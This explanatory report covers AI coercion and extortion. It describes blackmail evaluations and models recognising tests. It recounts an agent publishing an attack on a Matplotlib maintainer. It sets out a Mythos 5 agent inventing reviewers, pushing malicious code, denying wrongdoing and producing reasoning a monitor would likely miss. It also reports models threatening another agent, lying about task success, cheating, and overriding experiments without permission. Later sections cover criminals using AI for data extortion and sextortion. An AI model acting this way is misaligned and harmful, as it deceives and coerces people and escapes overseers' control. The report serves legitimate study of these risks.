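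Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced its rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from a different model and covers only blackmail, so we can't compare it directly with the 22% average in the table. A rate of 19% is still far too high for an agent with access to people's mail, but the result shows that a model can become less likely to use blackmail without seeing any examples of someone resisting the temptation.

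### What a perfect score shows

Anthropic has reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, gets a perfect score on the blackmail test, down from a blackmail rate of 96%. Haiku 4.5's score is hard to interpret because it and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Haiku 4.5's system card also didn't give full results for the three tests (Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognised them, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real emergency.

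After such training, Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training examples. They warn that training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem from the people looking for it. The scores of models from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence of a general change because those models were not trained on the near-copies. Anthropic also found that they behaved better in broader assessments.

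The scenario is also well known by now. *Agentic Misalignment* came with published code, and newer models may have learned about it from their training text. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether a new way of prompting models to reason about ethics would reduce blackmail and corporate espionage in versions of the 2025 scenarios. Models from several developers already refused under ordinary prompting, so there was nothing to reduce. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

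AI models also misbehave in tests that don't involve blackmail. In 2026, Lynch and Hughes's team built new simulations, including one in which an AI agent ran an experiment it had earlier objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. None of the Claude models acted secretly, but Opus 4.6 altered or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and disclosed this afterwards. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't measure how often such failures happen in practice. The results do show that a model that never resorts to blackmail in tests may still override people without threatening them.

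Newer models are also better at noticing tests. The Jerusalem Post describes a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. During simulated blackmail, this text sometimes indicated that the model had recognised a test without saying so. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, similar methods linked suspicion of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for giving little indication of whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse.

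A small experiment on a related model suggests that a model can behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a tempting task 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and measured cheating rather than threats, but it gives a specific reason to doubt that a model that behaves well in a recognisable blackmail test would also behave well in a real office.

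Anthropic seems to have moved on from the old test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists no separate section on blackmail. It instead includes an automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, in which the model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that it had monitored the model's use inside the company and found no overtly malicious actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the 5.2 models' risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, but added that their real-world behaviour is harder to predict because they often suspect they are being tested.

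The evidence suggests that Anthropic's training changed more than the models' answers to one test. The training on advice and stories worked without including the blackmail scenario, which would be surprising if the models had only memorised what to do in it. But a model that scores zero may have recognised the test, so its score doesn't prove that it would never blackmail a real person.

### Can later training undo the gains?

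Developers keep training a model after teaching it good conduct, and some of that later training may reward bad conduct. For example, a coding exercise with a badly written check can reward a model for fooling the check instead of solving the problem. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this by training a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution and then rewarding it for breaking the rules.

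One set of rewards encouraged the model to answer harmful requests when they were written as mathematics problems. Within 60 steps of training, models without the constitution training went from giving seriously harmful answers to 8% of these requests to giving them to 82%. Models with the constitution training had reached 60% by then, and they caught up by step 120. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply. One model's reasoning was that it could describe a home-made blade because the blade was only a small weapon.

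After learning to answer the disguised requests, every model also took harmful actions more often in the family of tests that includes blackmail, although nobody had rewarded it for threatening anyone. Learning to cheat in coding exercises had a similar but smaller effect. Later training can therefore make a model more willing to take harmful actions in scenarios like the blackmail test, even if that training is about something else.

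Kutasov and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion, because their gains survived later reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because that later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced the earlier lessons, while Khursheed and colleagues deliberately trained their models against such lessons. Ordinary commercial training probably falls somewhere in between. Some of the constitution's effects survived even the training by Khursheed and colleagues. For instance, on written tasks unlike the coding exercises, the models with constitution training still cheated about half as often as the original model.

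The disagreement about reasons is harder to resolve. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that gave the same rules with different justifications or none, and found that the justification made little difference. Even before the hostile training, none of the three constitutions had reduced harmful actions in the blackmail-family tests. But the constitution with the fullest justification based its rule against harm on America's interest in leading the AI industry. That is a strange reason not to hurt people, and it may teach a model less than the ethical explanations in Kutasov's examples. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one small model and trained it once on each constitution. Given their results, it isn't safe to assume that explaining a rule will protect it, but good explanations may still help.

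### Threats between AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises and reported sophisticated reasoning. Threats are a normal part of a nuclear crisis, as Schelling's work makes clear, so a model that makes them in such a game may just be playing its role. These simulations are better suited to studying how models use threats than whether they would make them without being told to.

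A test in a more ordinary setting gives better evidence on that question. In 2026, the research group Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) built a test in which a model has to get a dull office task done, such as tidying a data file. Only another AI worker, Atlas, can do it, and Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can write to Atlas again, or report the task as failed or complete. CaML graded the messages on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

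The results differed sharply by developer. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, or 74%, even though their instructions described them as peers with no authority over it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only one of 60. Atlas usually ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so these two were usually talking to another Claude model. They might show less restraint towards a model from another company.

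Authority made threats more common. In versions of the test that hid the ladder from the models, the four that readily made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations as peers (45%) and 166 of 240 as managers (69%). The peer rate was lower than the 74% in the version where models could see the ladder and graded their own messages. Showing a model a list that includes threats may make it more likely to threaten, although other differences between the versions could explain the gap.

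Some of these messages may be closer to warnings than to threats. In the scenario, Atlas faces decommissioning if it doesn't do the work, so a model that mentions this is partly passing on a fact. But the model also has some control over what happens to Atlas, because it decides whether to report the failure. This resembles the harder version of Nozick's union case, in which the employer really would close. The Claude models faced the same facts and almost never used them to pressure Atlas.

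CaML also tested whether models would lie about the outcome. When Grok and Gemini had no way to report failure, each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. Once they could report it, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once, but having the option did not reduce threats. Making it easy for agents to admit failure may therefore prevent some lies, but a firm can't expect this to stop them from threatening one another.

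Recognising the test did not make models less threatening here. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager, and it tended to threaten Atlas in those conversations. When CaML made it a peer, it mentioned a test in only 4 of 30 conversations but still made threats in nearly all 30. Atlas refused no matter what anyone wrote to it, so these figures measure how readily models make threats, not whether the threats work. The threats were also aimed at software, and a model that threatens another program to get a data file tidied might be less likely to threaten the person who requested the tidying.

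## Have AI agents put pressure on real people?

In two well-documented cases from 2026, AI agents put pressure on real people to get code into open-source software, but neither agent succeeded. Anyone can read this kind of software's code and propose changes, and its maintainers decide which changes to accept. One agent published a personal attack on a maintainer who had turned down its code. The other, during a security test, invented people to vouch for code that contained a hidden attack.

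### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him, published a 1,100-word attack on him on its blog, and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident, Shambaugh (2026) calls the attack defamatory. He thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

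Shambaugh answered in public instead. He spent hours that day writing his own account so the agent's version would not be the only one people found. He describes himself as "uniquely well-prepared" for such an attack. He already knew the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had also removed his details from companies that trade in personal data, frozen his credit reports and been careful about what he posted under his real name. The agent had a blog and whatever it could find about him online, which is much less leverage than the office agent has over the insurance manager.

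It also had nothing to offer him in return for giving in, because accepting the code after the attack appeared could not have undone the damage to his reputation. In the earlier inequality, *p* and *q* were almost equal, so even a large *H* gave him little reason to comply. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

### The operator and the personality file

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to Shambaugh, the operator said MJ Rathbun was a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects and to blog about the work.

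By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to answer without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The statement says "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not". The operator says their only response when the agent reported that people were objecting to its post was to tell it to act more professionally.

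Each OpenClaw agent has a file describing its character, which it reads at the start of each session and can edit. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to hold strong opinions, support free speech, stand its ground when it was right and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it. They also prohibited being an "asshole" or leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The operator did not know when the lines about standing its ground and free speech were added, so the agent may have written them itself.

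The file didn't tell the agent to attack anyone, which Shambaugh finds remarkable because people usually have to work hard to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. But it did give the agent the character of a proud, combative programmer, who might well respond to a rejection with an angry blog post. That fits Kutasov and colleagues' view that models in the blackmail test were acting out a story. The rule against being an asshole didn't prevent the attack, much as rules against blackmail only partly worked in the laboratory.

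### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. In the first case, either the operator wrote a combative personality file or the agent made the file combative through its own edits. He suspects a mixture of both.

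The best evidence that MJ Rathbun wasn't a person posing as an agent is its activity on GitHub, the website where it proposed its code. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also researched and wrote posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could by hand. The operator could still have sent it a short order at any point during those 59 hours.

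Shambaugh doubts that the operator was trying to provoke people, because the agent apologised and did not attack anyone else. The operator's clumsy prose also looks nothing like the agent's. But the operator is anonymous, nobody has logs of the messages between the operator and the agent, and the personality file could be made up. Money is also a possible motive, because someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent probably created it.

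His odds seem reasonable, though they rest partly on the word of the operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their own role. The agent therefore probably attacked a person on its own initiative, but there is about a one-in-four chance that it didn't. The answer matters less to other potential targets, because if the operator did order the attack, anyone with similar software could order another.

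### How readers reacted

The attack seems to have turned many people against the agent. The operator mentioned negative feedback on the link to the post and complained of a "mob". Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog said people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with text designed to make Anthropic's models stop reading. One of them added that there were many attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and that the humans were scaring him more than the software was.

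Many of the other commenters sympathised with Shambaugh or blamed the operator. One compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. Another thought the attack was so unlike the agent's other posts that they suspected the involvement of a person who had come to identify with the character. One person wrote that the agent would have said nothing bad about Shambaugh if he had treated it better. People who comment on a victim's blog have usually read the victim's side first, so we can't infer from their reactions what someone who had seen only the agent's post would believe.

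Shambaugh wrote that his reply had worked "for now", but that the next thousand targets would not be as well prepared. He also faced more falsehoods when Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site retracted the article and its reporter apologised, but Shambaugh worried that readers would take the retraction to mean that the attack had never happened.

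MJ Rathbun kept submitting code to other projects. After its operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

### Fake identities in a security test

Five months later, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pressed another maintainer to accept its code, this time during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The test measured how well AI models could break into computer networks. In 122 runs with seven models, each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

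AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

While trying to complete the exercise, that agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected with the simulated network, and proposed a change to the project with malicious code hidden inside. It then created several fake identities to get the change approved. One posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also emailed developers, pressing them to approve the change. When another GitHub user said publicly that the code was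 malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and claimed to have corrected an innocent mistake. It also considered starting again under a new name.

The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected an attack had opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it warned that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

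The agent's pressure depended on people believing its lies. Support from a second reviewer matters only if the reviewer is a separate person, and a description that makes code sound harmless works only until someone examines the code. The maintainer also lost almost nothing by refusing, whereas approving a stranger's code could have endangered everyone who used the project. The public warning may have made it easier to refuse, just as participants in Milgram's experiments were more likely to stop when they saw others do so.

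### How much did the test conditions matter?

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task by legitimate means, much as Anthropic's blackmail test closed off the ethical options. The public can't use the models in this configuration, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

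These conditions explain how the agent could reach real people, but only partly explain why it deceived them. It was supposed to be hacking a simulated network, and nobody had asked it to invent reviewers. AISI also found unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that models from both companies had broken into outside organisations in earlier incidents, but without any obvious attempt to con people.

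### Did the model believe its target was real?

In August, AISI could not say how much the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews reports that at one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet still treated the developers as part of the exercise. If the agent believed that the maintainer was a character in a test, the incident would look more like a dangerous misunderstanding than a willingness to deceive people.

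AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up study on October 23. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs they let the model carry on, with another AI system simulating the websites so that nobody could get hurt. In others they asked the model about the maintainer.

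After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to carry on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When its notes also included a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. A direct prohibition was far more effective than evidence about the victim, and might have worked even better in the user's instructions, where such rules normally appear.

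While attacking, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the goal of finishing the task. In other runs, the model attacked without considering real-world harm.

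It isn't certain that Mythos 5 knew the truth and didn't care. A model may reach one conclusion in the middle of a task and another when someone asks it a question. The researchers also relied on what the model wrote, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Still, an honest mistake is a poor explanation when clear evidence that the model was wrong didn't change what it did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) independently examined the same behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from a fixed point in the original run, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*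 (2026).

The company also said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a similar incident inside Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

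### Was Mythos 5 an exception?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They then looked at the reasons the models gave for not going through with it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
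| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
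| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might succeed. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models have become more trustworthy or just better at recognising tests. The table counts attempts to deliver malicious code whether or not the model put pressure on anyone, so it doesn't show how often models would invent reviewers or harass a maintainer.

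### Was either case coercion?

Neither agent made a plain conditional threat. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh after he refused, and there is no sign that it warned him beforehand what would happen if he did. By Nozick's conditions, that is closer to punishment than to coercion. But people can also coerce someone by harming them until they give in, as an army does in a siege. If Shambaugh is right that the agent was trying to shame him into changing his mind, it was attempting something similar. It failed partly because he had no reason to think giving in would end the harm.

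The attack might influence other maintainers more than it influenced Shambaugh. Someone who has read about him may hesitate before rejecting an agent's code, even if that agent never mentions a hostile post. But nobody knows whether any maintainer has accepted code for this reason.

The Mythos 5 agent mainly used deception. Its fake reviewer gave the maintainer a false reason to trust the code, and its messages added social pressure, so the whole effort was social engineering. If the maintainer refused, all they had to fear from the agent was disapproval from made-up people.

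Both targets also had an advantage over the insurance manager, because neither had to hide anything to get help. Shambaugh could publish the whole story, and other people could inspect the malicious code.

The closest report of a real AI agent threatening blackmail is uncorroborated. In January 2026 Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, told TechCrunch that an agent had found inappropriate emails in an employee's inbox and threatened to send them to the board after the employee tried to overrule it. Ballistic has a stake in Witness AI, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, so Meftah had a financial interest in people taking the danger seriously.

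## How do criminals use AI to threaten people?

The AI agent MJ Rathbun may have attacked Scott Shambaugh without being told to, but an AI system that helps an extortionist usually does so because a person asked it to, often after lying about the purpose. Most documented cases involve stolen company data, fake kidnappings or sexual images. AI has clearly made parts of this work faster, but there is much less evidence that it has made extortion more common or victims more likely to pay.

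### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Extortion usually involves choosing a target, getting or faking leverage, making contact, setting the demand and negotiating. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI doing most of this. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal told the agent that the work was authorised security testing.

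Claude chose targets by scanning thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, so the victims were mostly those with vulnerable systems. It then helped to break in, decided which data to copy, and sorted the stolen records by how the criminal could make money from them. The criminal contacted victims through ransom notes that Claude had written and that appeared on the victims' computers. The notes included the victim's finances and number of employees, references to its industry's regulations, and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

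Claude also analysed the stolen financial records to match each demand to what the victim could afford. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't report what anyone paid, so we can't tell whether Claude's estimates were accurate.

The agent also drew up "profit plans" for the data. Besides extorting the organisation, the criminal could sell its records or extort the people named in them. So an organisation that paid would have had little reason to think its donors or patients were safe.

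There is less evidence that criminals use AI to negotiate. Claude's reports to the criminal included negotiating advice, but Anthropic doesn't describe Claude bargaining with a victim. In 2025 the security firm EclecticIQ reported that a ransomware gang called GLOBAL GROUP was advertising AI-driven negotiation to its partners, but the advertising doesn't show that the software negotiates well.

### Data extortion in 2026

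In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first extortion attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent broke into a server whose owner had not installed a year-old security fix, then moved to a database on another machine. According to The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*, it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When one login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working correction 31 seconds later, which Sysdig thinks is too fast for a person.

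The extortion was badly executed. The agent displayed the decryption key once and never saved it, so nobody could have restored the data. The Bitcoin address in the note was an example from developers' documentation, which the model had probably seen in training. Paying would have helped neither the victim nor the attacker, but the victim couldn't have known that from the note.

Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) argues that an unskilled human was still directing the model. Sysdig also sells tools for detecting such attacks, and nobody had independently confirmed its account when The Decoder reported it. The two companies may not disagree much, since a person could have chosen extortion as the goal and left an agent to do everything else.

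More experienced criminals use AI too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts. 24tv.ua's *Звіт Anthropic про зловживання Claude розкриває деталі масштабних кібератак* reports that the criminals searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys. In one attack, they stole more than a terabyte of data, including bank card and national identity numbers. In another, they collected login tokens for 40 corporate systems in 34 hours. Infostart's *Most androidos alkalmazásokból segített felhasználói adatokat lopni az AI* (2026) reports that AI did almost all the work in the 34-hour attack.

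These thefts show AI collecting leverage rather than making threats. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones.

Some of the most profitable data extortion still depends on people. The Silent Ransom Group targets American law firms because their clients' secrets give it leverage. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes the group's members phoning employees while posing as technical support and, in some cases, walking into offices and persuading staff to let them use a computer. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, attributes much of a 176% rise in the average ransom its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 to this campaign.

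When criminals lock a company's files, its executives fear that it can't operate. If the criminals only copy the files, the company can keep working, so they have to make the executives fear lawsuits, regulators and angry clients instead.

### Fake kidnappings

In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man said he had the girl and demanded $1 million, then lowered the demand to $50,000. Other parents nearby called the police and DeStefano's husband, who found that the girl was safe on a ski trip. That June DeStefano told a US Senate subcommittee that she had been certain the voice was her daughter's. She and many others believe the caller used AI to clone the voice, but nobody has established how he produced it.

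It is often unclear whether the voice in a fake kidnapping call was cloned. Criminals faked kidnappings long before voice cloning by having an accomplice scream in the background, and a terrified parent can't reliably judge a few seconds of audio. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says that criminals now use cloning to imitate relatives in distress, and that the scam is spreading to other family members, close friends and new kinds of emergency. In December 2025, the FBI also warned about fake kidnappers who altered photos or videos to make it look as if they held someone.

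The caller exploits fear for another person's life. The threatened harm is so great that a parent who can't quickly check may pay even if she thinks the call is almost certainly fake. Urgency narrows people's attention and discourages them from hanging up to check. Unlike a blackmail victim, the parent has nothing to be ashamed of, and DeStefano got help within minutes because other people were with her.

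### Sexual extortion with fabricated images

Sextortion used to require a sexual image of the victim, or at least a convincing claim to have one. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photos from social media into explicit fakes and threatening to send them to the victims' families and friends. Criminals can now threaten people this way even if they have never taken or shared a sexual picture.

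In February 2025 Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died by suicide after someone demanded $3,000 and threatened to send his friends and family an AI-generated nude image of him, according to his parents. The demand was small compared with company ransoms, but far more than most 16-year-olds can pay.

This kind of extortion relies on shame and the fear of exclusion, and those feelings also keep victims from telling anyone. A teenager may expect to get in trouble with their parents or the police as well, even though the criminal made the image.

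### Why fabricated leverage can work

A threat depends on what its target believes will happen, so criminals can use AI to fake their leverage. When a scammer clones a child's voice to fake a kidnapping, the threat stops working as soon as the parent reaches her child. But a teenager threatened with a fabricated image may know it is fake and still have reason to fear it, because the extortionist really can send it to classmates, and those who believe it will react as though it were genuine.

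A victim who can honestly say the image is fake may suffer less harm, particularly as more people learn how easy such fakes are to make. But this does little to assure the victim that paying will end the threat. Deleting a fake offers even less protection than deleting a real photo, because the blackmailer can make another in seconds. The promise to delete it is therefore worth almost nothing, and a victim who realizes this has less reason to pay.

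Data extortionists can exaggerate as well. A company that can't tell what data a thief took has to rely on the thief's description. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) warns that extortionists who work alone or in small groups may overstate what they hold or misunderstand its value. It advises victims to ask for samples and test them before reacting to a deadline.

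### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is unusual in separating complaints that mention AI. Its figures for 2025 are:

| Type of crime | Complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | $20.9 billion | $893 million |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | $122.5 million | $2.9 million |
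| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | $32.3 million | $0 |

About 2% of extortion complaints mentioned AI, roughly the same share as for all complaints. The true share could be far higher, because victims rarely know how a criminal found them or wrote the message, though some may wrongly blame AI. The zero for ransomware is especially uninformative because, according to the FBI, some organisations report no loss. The FBI's totals also usually exclude lost business and repair costs.

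Cloned-voice kidnapping scams are hard to find in these figures because the FBI discusses them under romance and confidence fraud instead of extortion. It reports losses of more than $5 million from "distress" scams but doesn't say how many of the calls used a cloned voice.

The bureau also received more than 75,000 sextortion reports, but doesn't report how many involved AI. The extortion total probably includes most of them. Victims under 20 filed 11,316 reports and lost an average of about $115, while those aged 60 or over filed 6,121 and lost about $2,400. Financial losses are a bad measure of harm to the young. Extortion was the most common complaint from children aged 17 or under, and the FBI referred more than 5,700 reports involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases.

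European figures include even less detail about AI. Europol doesn't take complaints from the public, and its assessments of online crime mostly describe trends. In Britain, the National Crime Agency said police received an average of 117 sextortion reports a month from under-18s in the first five months of 2024, but it did not say how many involved fabricated images.

### How often victims pay

Nobody has good figures on how often people pay after a fake kidnapping call or a threat to release a fabricated image. Several businesses publish estimates of how often companies pay, and most show payment becoming rarer.

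The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, according to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) gives a figure of 29%, down from 63% a year earlier. The security firm GuidePoint saw a similar fall among clients it negotiated for, but its latest rate is based on only about six payments (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

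Two sources don't fit the trend. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that more of the victims seen by the security consultancy S-RM are paying. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that about half of victims with encrypted data pay, as they have for four years.

| Source of estimate | Victims covered | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
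|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | Its own cases | 36% (April to June 2024) | 19% (April to June 2026) |
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims generally | 63% (2024) | 28% or 29% (2025) |
| GuidePoint | Clients in negotiations | 50% (July to September 2025) | Just under 21% (July to September 2026) |
| S-RM | Its own cases | 14% (2024) | 24% (2025) |
| Sophos | Victims whose data was encrypted | About 50% (four-year average) | 48% (2026) |

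Much of the disagreement arises because the samples include different victims. Sophos leaves out victims who stopped the attack before encryption, who have less reason to pay. The fall from 63% that Chainalysis reports is harder to explain, since Coveware's quarterly payment rate never went above 36% in 2024. Coveware's rate rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, though nearly 80% of its cases still ended without payment.

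Payment rates have fallen most clearly in extortion that relies on stolen data alone. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows the Cl0p gang, which repeatedly exploited flaws in widely used business software to steal data from many companies at once. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid in 2021. In the MOVEit campaign of 2023, about 2.5% of some 2,000 to 3,000 organisations paid. By 2024, Coveware recorded no payments from a campaign that hit several hundred.

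A gang that threatens 2,000 people and persuades 2.5% of them collects 50 payments, twice as many as if it had threatened 100 people and persuaded 25%. The break-even rate therefore matters more to an extortionist than a high success rate.

### What happens to those who pay

Victims of data theft who pay the thieves get only a promise that the data will stay private, and several gangs have not kept that promise. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and the names of the customers, and made its own threats.

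MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, also paid to have stolen data deleted that summer. The gang, known as The Gentlemen, later listed MIP's clients on its website to get ransoms from them too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

A gang that intends to keep a victim's secret may still fail to do so. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the group's leaked chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. A victim's estimate of *q* therefore has to include the risk that someone steals the gang's records.

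Refusing to pay is also risky. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) describes how the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail rejected a demand for $12.3 million and Berlin's state government rejected one for 30 bitcoins. The gangs published data from both. Paying might have delayed or prevented this, and Coveware by Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk for a while.

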